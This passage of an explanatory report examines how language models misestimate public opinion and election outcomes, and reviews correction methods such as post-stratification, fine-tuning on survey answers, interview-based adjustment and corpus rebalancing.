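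People with no past vote or firm party could have corrected this error, but the simulation was least accurate for them. Verasight's June study of national opinion had found that the model pulled every group towards an even split. If young people and new voters strongly favoured the Democrats in November, that pull would have hidden their preference.

Jonaitis and colleagues report that adding biographies, memories and news to purely demographic profiles moved the estimates towards the Democrats. They call this the right direction, which implies that the demographic profiles alone gave estimates less Democratic than the polls, but the additions moved the estimates too far. Such details give a model more room to supply its own picture of people, and Li and colleagues found the same shift when a model wrote more of each profile.

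This explanation is a hypothesis. The studies also differ in the office at stake, the benchmark and the instructions given to the models. Verasight could test its half of the explanation by rerunning its simulation without the adjustment to the 2024 results. If the Republican lean shrank or reversed, the adjustment was the cause.

A bias toward the previous election's result could also explain part of the pro-Harris error in 2024. Harris's share of the two-party vote was about 3 points lower than Biden's in 2020, so a simulation that repeated 2020 would have overestimated her share by about 3 points, which is within the range that Duan and colleagues found. But it would not have given Harris every state, as Li and colleagues' biographies did, or put the Democrats 18.7 points ahead in 2026.

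Outdated information and a left lean should produce different errors over several elections. Errors from outdated information should favour whichever party has since lost voters. A lean from the training text or from post-training should favour the Democrats every time, unless an adjustment such as Verasight's outweighs it. Two elections, simulated with different methods, are too few to tell these causes apart.

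### Systems that read the polls

A chatbot can rely less on its own picture of voters if it looks up polls before answering. Wheeler (2026), in *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, tested this informally in October 2026 with ten chatbots, including Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. When told to read the polls, the betting markets and Wheeler's own forecast, all ten predicted that Democrats would win both the House and the Senate. Without the polls, six predicted that Republicans would keep the Senate.

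The six chatbots were wrong in the opposite direction from a left lean. Republicans held the Senate before the election, which may have led these chatbots to predict little change. Wheeler took one answer per question from each chatbot, so some answers might differ on a second try.

Forecasting bots gather news and other evidence before they estimate a probability. In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues built one that makes several forecasts and combines them. According to *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, its performance approached or surpassed that of human forecasters.

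That result concerns events in general, and such bots may be better or worse at forecasting elections than other events. Even an excellent election forecast would be little evidence that a model has an accurate picture of the public, because a bot can forecast well by averaging polls of real people.

Relying on polls also exposes these systems to fake ones. On 20 October 2026, Wedgewood Polls admitted to making up survey data after the poll-averaging site 50+1 questioned its figures. Its polls had already entered several averages, including that of The New York Times. Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, had spent months checking how seven AI and search services answered voters' questions about 63 competitive races. Wedgewood had appeared in answers about 15 midterm races.

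One small firm did this in about four months, without any control over the models' training text. Its influence was more like that of a state press than of heavy posters, because it was a single source supplying figures on a subject that few others covered. The risk is probably greatest in races with few genuine polls, where one more poll can noticeably move the average.

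## Methods of correcting the skew

Chatbots that look up polls depend on corrections that pollsters have already made to their samples. Researchers have tried similar corrections on people's posts and on the models that learn from them. They can change how much each group counts, retrain the model on survey answers, use interviews to adjust its final estimate, or leave some details about each voter out of the prompt. Developers could also change the training corpus.

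### Weighting groups to their true size

Post-stratification averages the estimates for separate groups by the groups' true sizes. If Nⱼ is the number of people in group j and yⱼ is the estimated support among them, then:

estimate = (N₁y₁ + N₂y₂ + … + N_J y_J) ÷ (N₁ + N₂ + … + N_J)

The formula does not include the number of respondents from each group, so a group ten times as likely to answer gains no extra weight.

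In the best-known test, *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015) polled Xbox players during the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election, collecting 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people under 30 made up 65% and 19%. Without adjustment, the answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost.

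Wang and colleagues sorted voters by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. This produced 176,256 groups, about one for every two respondents, so many groups had few respondents or none. They therefore used multilevel regression, which estimates how much each trait shifts support and keeps estimates close to the average where there is little data. They took the group sizes from the 2008 exit polls. On the day before the 2012 election, their estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote was off by 0.6 points. Across the 50 states and Washington, DC, their average error was 2.5 points.

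The method assumes that the people sampled from each group resemble a random draw from everyone in it. This is plausible for Xbox players once the groups include party, ideology and past vote, because owning a games console reveals little more about someone's politics. It is less plausible for political posts, because politics partly determines who posts. Democrats on Twitter were more liberal than other Democrats in Pew's 2020 data, so weighting tweets by party would give Democrats their correct share of the total but still make them look too liberal. Adding ideology to the groups would fix that, but liberal Democrats who post may differ from those who don't in other ways, such as how much they dislike Republicans.

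The mix of people who respond also changes over time. Most polls in 2012 showed large swings, especially around the first presidential debate. Gelman, Goel and colleagues found in *The Mythical Swing Voter* that the make-up of the daily samples varied more with campaign events than people's voting intentions did. The mix of people who post probably shifts with events in the same way, as the jumps in tweets about German parties in 2013 suggest.

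### Estimating votes from social-media accounts

Weighting a sample requires knowing the traits of the people in it, and most accounts do not list them. In *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, Cerina and Duch (2025) used a language model to guess these traits. They collected tweets that mentioned Donald Trump or Joe Biden before the 2020 election. They then gave GPT-3.5 Turbo each user's name, location, description and last ten tweets, and had it choose the most likely age, sex, ethnicity, income, education, 2016 vote and 2020 vote.

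Crowd workers labelled the same accounts as the model, and according to the published counts, the two agreed on the 2020 vote for 81% of 3,537 accounts. The model identified only 71 of the 354 users whom the workers expected not to vote. Compared with a second, reliable human rater, it would also have put 590 more of every 1,000 users in households earning over $100,000.

Both the workers and the model found more than twice as many Biden voters as Trump voters. Cerina and Duch expected this to distort estimates within groups, so they added a correction that the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng had developed for samples selected by outcome. For each candidate, it is:

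correction = log[(n₁ ÷ N₁) ÷ (n₀ ÷ N₀)]

Here n₁ and N₁ are the candidate's supporters in the sample and in the population, and n₀ and N₀ are everyone else. Suppose 60% of a sample supports a candidate who has 52% support nationally. The candidate's supporters are then 1.38 times as likely as other people to be in the sample, because (60 ÷ 52) ÷ (40 ÷ 48) = 1.38. Dividing the odds of support in every group by 1.38 lowers 60% support to 52%, 70% to 63% and 30% to 24%.

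This correction addresses the main weakness of post-stratification because it accounts for the possibility that supporters of one side are more likely to post than others in their group. But it assumes that this tendency is about equally strong in every group. It also requires the national figure, which must come from outside the sample. Cerina and Duch took it from the forecasts of FiveThirtyEight, a site that averaged polls of real people.

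In simulations, ordinary post-stratification on samples selected this way had an average bias 9.3 points larger than on random samples. The correction reduced this gap to 1.5 points. The table below shows how well the method estimated the 2020 state results. The typical error is the root-mean-square error of the margin between Trump and Biden.

| Source of the state estimates | Typical error | Average lean |
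|---|---|---|
| 4,459 accounts, labelled by the model from 10 tweets each | 6 points | 5 points too Democratic |
| 30,154 accounts, labelled by the model from at least 5 tweets each | 10 points | 9 points too Democratic |
| Accounts labelled by crowd workers | 11 points | 9 points too Democratic |
| FiveThirtyEight | 5 points | 4 points too Democratic |
| 2016 results plus the true national swing | 3 points | 1 point too Republican |

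Cerina and Duch describe the best version as on a par with FiveThirtyEight, but the two are not independent because the correction pulls the estimates towards FiveThirtyEight's national figure. This may have passed on some of the polls' lean towards Biden. The larger sample did worse, and its 90% intervals contained the true margin in only 14% of states, as we would expect from Meng's Big Data Paradox. The test was also not out-of-sample, since OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo after the election.

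Cerina (2025), in *PoSSUM*, used a related method during the 2024 campaign, with a version of GPT-4o whose training ended in October 2023. Half of the search for accounts used the candidates' names, and the other half used topics trending on X to reach people who care less about politics. The final poll, based on about 1,050 accounts, had the right winner in 50 of 51 contests, all but Nevada. Copying the 2020 map would have been right in 45.

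The vote shares were less accurate. The typical error in the margin was 7.3 points, but about 3 points in the seven swing states, and the estimates leaned 2.6 points against Trump on average. Polls showed Hispanic voters moving 18.9 points towards the Republicans since 2020, while Cerina's method found 1.1 points. Cerina suggests that the model may have labelled right-leaning Hispanic users as white, partly because it assumes that minorities do not support Republicans. If so, no weighting could have corrected the estimate, because the accounts were in the wrong groups.

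### Training models on survey answers

Survey results can also go into the model itself. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on 3,229 multiple-choice questions from Pew's surveys. For each question they had the percentage of each of 22 population groups that chose each option. The model receives a question and the name of a group, and it gives a probability for each answer letter. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of figures:

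divergence = sum over the options of p × log(p ÷ q)

Here p is the share of the group that chose the option and q is the model's probability for it. The measure is zero when the model's probabilities match the group's shares. If a group answers 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the model gives 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the measure is 0.46. Most of this comes from the option that 40% of the group chose, since the model gave it only 10%.

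Pretraining gives the most weight to the people who write most. This method instead takes the same number of examples from each group, and pollsters have already adjusted the survey answers to represent the group. A person who never posts therefore counts as much as one who posts every hour, as long as both answer surveys.

Suh and colleagues tested the models on about 500 Pew questions on other topics and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers, where lower is better.

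| | New Pew topics | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Same probability for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B after training on surveys | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Random resample of the real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The training also reduced differences in accuracy between groups. With Llama 2 7B, the distance fell from 0.208 to 0.107 for very conservative people and from 0.151 to 0.094 for moderates, so the gap between them shrank from 0.057 to 0.013. The training closed 45% of the distance between prompting alone and the resample for age groups, which were not in the training data, compared with 47% for the groups that were.

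*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar target with country-level results from two international surveys. Its method did substantially better than the alternatives, even for questions, countries and an entire survey that the model had not trained on.

*LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) reports that three recent models did not always beat a simple program that predicts survey answers from how similar the questions are in meaning, and it calls for this comparison to become standard. Some of the gains on "unseen" questions might therefore come from those questions' resemblance to the training questions. Suh and colleagues did not compare their models with such a program.

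A model's answers can also become less varied as they become more accurate. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) concludes that training on survey answers can erase differences between cultures. In its tests, which used the World Values Survey, this training raised the accuracy of the open model Qwen 3.5 9B on two questions from 10% and 19% to between 48% and 63%. A model can make such gains by learning each question's most common answer. Training on the percentage of a group that chose each answer should reduce this risk, because giving only the most common answer would not match those percentages.

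In *Learning from Convenience Samples*, Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to the problem of heavy posters, because their models learned from a small, unrepresentative group and had to make predictions about everyone. The data came from a survey of voters in Germany's 2017 election. One set of models trained only on students (6% of respondents), another only on people from the eastern state of Thuringia (5%), and a third only on unemployed people (2%).

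Language models trained on students came closer to the national vote shares than standard statistical classifiers or language models without this extra training. When the training data came from Thuringia, the advantage was less clear, because the classifiers matched the vote shares about as well. When it came from unemployed people, GPT-4o without extra training did best. Holtdirk and colleagues attribute the successes to what the models had learned about the wider population in pretraining. That knowledge probably included the 2017 result, which the classifiers lacked.

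Training on surveys cannot correct for people who refuse to take them, and it captures opinion only at the time of the interviews. Suh and colleagues leave open how well their models would follow changes over time. They also measured only the probabilities the models gave to answer letters, so their results don't show whether a chatbot would describe the public more accurately in its own words.

### Adjusting the model's figure with real answers

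A cheaper correction leaves the model unchanged and measures its error on a small sample of people. The estimate is the model's average over many simulated profiles plus the average difference between real and simulated answers in the sample (real minus simulated). Suppose 62% of 10,000 simulated people support a proposal. Researchers then interview 200 real people, and 50% support it. When the model simulates the same 200 people, 61% do. The difference is −11 points, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 11 = 51%.

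The average of many such estimates would be correct however biased the model is, provided the 200 people are a random sample of the same population. Its precision is a separate matter. With N simulated profiles and n interviews, the variance is:

variance = (variance of the simulated answers ÷ N) + (variance of the gap between each person's real and simulated answers ÷ n)

More simulation shrinks only the first part, which is already tiny with 10,000 profiles. The second part depends on the number of interviews and on how well the model predicts individuals. If the model predicts 72% of people correctly, as the best one did in Shor and colleagues' test, the standard error is 3.7 points. That is slightly larger than the 3.5 points from using the 200 interviews alone, because the model's mistakes about individuals add more noise than its simulated answers remove.

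A refinement avoids this by using only part of the model's information:

estimate = real average + λ × (simulated average over all profiles − simulated average over the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the simple version, and λ = 0 ignores the model. The best value depends on how closely real and simulated answers vary together from person to person. Here it is about 0.46, which gives an estimate of 50.5% with a standard error of 3.2 points. That is as precise as about 250 interviews without a model, so the 10,000 simulated people add about as much precision as 50 more interviews would.

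Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, found smaller gains. They estimated average answers to three questions, about food intake, living standards and the Supreme Court. Estimates from four ways of simulating respondents were off by 35% to 86% of the true average. Correcting them with 100 real answers reduced the average error to between 3% and 5%. With λ = 1, the results were about as precise as a survey with a third fewer real respondents. With λ tuned to the data, the model added the equivalent of one to seven people, on average, to a sample of 100.

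One of the four methods was training a model on the survey collection that Suh and colleagues built. Without correction, this method had an error of 33% on the Supreme Court question and 45% on living standards, about the same as prompts that gave only people's traits (31% and 48%). Krsteski and colleagues conclude that researchers with a fixed number of real answers should use most of them for correction rather than training.

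The value of real answers also varies by question. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) defines a question's difficulty, A, as the variance that remains in each person's answer after making the best use of the model's prediction. When the number of simulated profiles is very large, the variance of the estimate is A ÷ n, where n is the number of real interviews for that question. Total error across questions of equal cost and importance is smallest when researchers allocate interviews in proportion to the square root of A. If one question has a difficulty of 0.25 and another 0.09, the square roots are 0.5 and 0.3, so 800 interviews would be split 500 to 300.

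A model whose average answer is close to correct is still useless here if it gives everyone the same answer, because researchers can't learn from it how people differ and must rely entirely on the interviews. Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested answers simulated by Gemini 2.5 Flash on 133 questions from the 2024 Cooperative Election Study. On 40 of them, the best option was to ignore the model. It often gave nearly uniform answers on vote choice, Ukraine and Gaza.

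Researchers cannot calculate A before interviewing anyone, so Ye and Yoganarasimhan trained a program to predict it from the wording of past questions. Using the predictions to allocate interviews reduced the squared error by 10.5% compared with an ordinary survey of the same size. Correcting the estimates without reallocating interviews reduced it by only 1.5%. A mistaken prediction of A wastes interviews but does not bias the result.

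These methods help pollsters get slightly more information from each interview. They do little for someone who asks a chatbot about public opinion, because each correction applies to one question in one population and doesn't change the model's other answers.

### Unequal errors between groups of voters

A correction that makes the overall estimate more accurate can make the estimates for some groups less accurate. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, point out that in Krsteski and colleagues' data, a correction based on the whole population cut the error for non-Hispanic white people by 45% but raised it for women by 59%. Avoiding this would take enough interviews in each group to correct each one separately.

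Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, looked for a way to correct the skew without further interviews. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B simulate the votes of thousands of respondents to the American National Election Studies in 2012, 2016 and 2020. In 2020, both models matched about 85% of individual votes and came within about 3 points of the real Democratic share overall. But Claude's Democratic share among men was 8 to 11 points too low in every election, and its share among women was too high. The simulated gender gap was about three times the real one.

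Repeating the question did not help, since Claude gave the same vote in all five attempts for more than 99% of people. Leaving a trait out of the profile sometimes did. For the 2020 respondents, Qi and colleagues removed one trait at a time and measured the errors for the groups that the trait defines:

| Trait removed | Claude: largest group error | Llama: largest group error |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 10.7 → 6.2 points | 4.9 → 3.8 points |
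| Education | 10.9 → 3.9 points | 6.3 → 7.2 points |
| Race | 12.4 → 18.5 points | 13.6 → 12.4 points |

Removing gender helped because the models gave it too much weight. When Claude was told only a voter's gender, it gave the same answer all 20 times for men and all 20 times for women. Removing race instead raised the average error across racial groups by about 40% in both models, and Claude's Democratic share for Black voters went from within 1 point of the real figure to 18.5 points too low. No other trait in the profile could replace the information that race provided about those voters.

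Instructions to be fair did worse. Qi and colleagues told Claude to avoid under-representing the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community. For the 2020 election, this raised its error for Native American voters from 12.4 to 25.8 points, though the sample included only 89 of them. Changing Llama's internal activity to steer how it represented race moved nearly every affected vote towards the Democrats.

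These results fit a model that exaggerates differences between groups, whether because of partisan posts, journalists' accounts of "the women's vote", or a tendency to choose the most likely answer. They also show a limit of removing traits. Qi and colleagues had to compare the simulation with real votes to learn that including gender made it less accurate and including race did not, and a pollster working before an election doesn't have those votes.

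### Deciding whether a correction can work

Tigre and Souto divide the errors of a simulated panel into those from having the wrong mix of people and those from giving the wrong answers for people of a given kind. Suppose half the population is under 40, and that 60% of the under-40s and 40% of the over-40s support a proposal, so true support is 50%. A simulated panel is 70% under 40, and 70% of its under-40s support the proposal. The panel's estimate is 61%, with 4 points of the error coming from the wrong mix and 7 from the wrong answers. Weighting the panel to the right ages lowers the estimate to 55%, but 5 points of error remain, which only real answers from under-40s could reveal.

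The framework has three possible outcomes: trust the panel, correct it, or abandon it. Researchers can trust the panel only if it has already matched real answers to the question at hand. To correct it, they need a list of everyone they invited, a record of who replied, and the answers given. Every kind of person must also have had some chance of replying, and among people with the same known traits, replying must not have depended on the answer.

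Tigre and Souto used simulations to test a correction that combines a model of who replies with a model of what they answer. When at least one of the two models was right, the error stayed below 0.03 on the scale they used. When people's willingness to reply depended on their answer, the error was about 0.23. The corrected figure still looked precise, but its 95% intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time.

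Web text does not meet these standards. Nobody has a list of everyone who could have posted about a tariff, and many people had almost no chance of posting. Those who did may well have posted because of their opinion. A researcher can still use posts to estimate opinion, but only with outside information about the public, such as the national polls that Cerina and Duch used.

### Rebalancing the training corpus

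All of these methods leave the pretraining text unchanged. Rebalancing it would require labelling documents by political lean or author, choosing a target balance, and retraining the model. Developers could reach the target by dropping documents, repeating them, or giving them different weights in training.

In Dolma 3, dropping 43% of the documents that Ceron and colleagues classed as left-leaning would make the two sides equal by their labels and remove less than 2% of the corpus. But their classifier makes errors, and at the rates it showed on news articles, a corpus that looked balanced would still have about 1.7 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

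The balance to aim for is also open to dispute. Equal numbers of left and right documents do not represent the public, which is unevenly divided on most questions and includes many people with no firm side. A corpus of English text comes from many countries, and a position near the centre in Sweden can be on the left in the United States. On subjects such as climate change, dropping documents from one side could remove accurate information. Whoever sets the balance also gains some of the influence that a state press has over models.

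Balancing left and right would also not correct for the excess of strong partisans that Pew found among people who tweet about politics. Counting each author equally would address heavy posting more directly, since frequent and occasional posters would carry the same weight. It would still leave out people who write nothing, because they have no text to weight. If 6% of people write about politics and each counts the same, the relative spread in the posting formula is still √(0.94 ÷ 0.06), or about 4. Equal weights would also require developers to recognise the same author across websites, which is difficult and would raise privacy concerns.

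Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any companies already balance their training text politically. Researchers have tested parts of the idea by removing toxic text or swapping pronouns in training documents, and both methods reduced social bias. But Nadkarni and colleagues had difficulty stopping a model from learning facts, which suggests that removing openly political documents may have less effect than expected.

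A related method, Modular Pluralism, trains several copies of a pretrained model, each on text from a chosen community, and uses another model to combine their outputs. When Suh and colleagues tested it on Pew questions, it misidentified the most common answer 56% of the time, down from 73% with prompts alone. But its percentages were further from the real ones than if it had given every option equal probability (0.285 against 0.178), because it put too much probability on one answer.

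A model pretrained on a balanced corpus would still go through post-training, where the imbalance can be larger, as it was in OLMo 3's example answers. The skew at that stage may also come from data with no partisan text to rebalance, since most of Fulay and colleagues' reward models leaned left even after training on facts.
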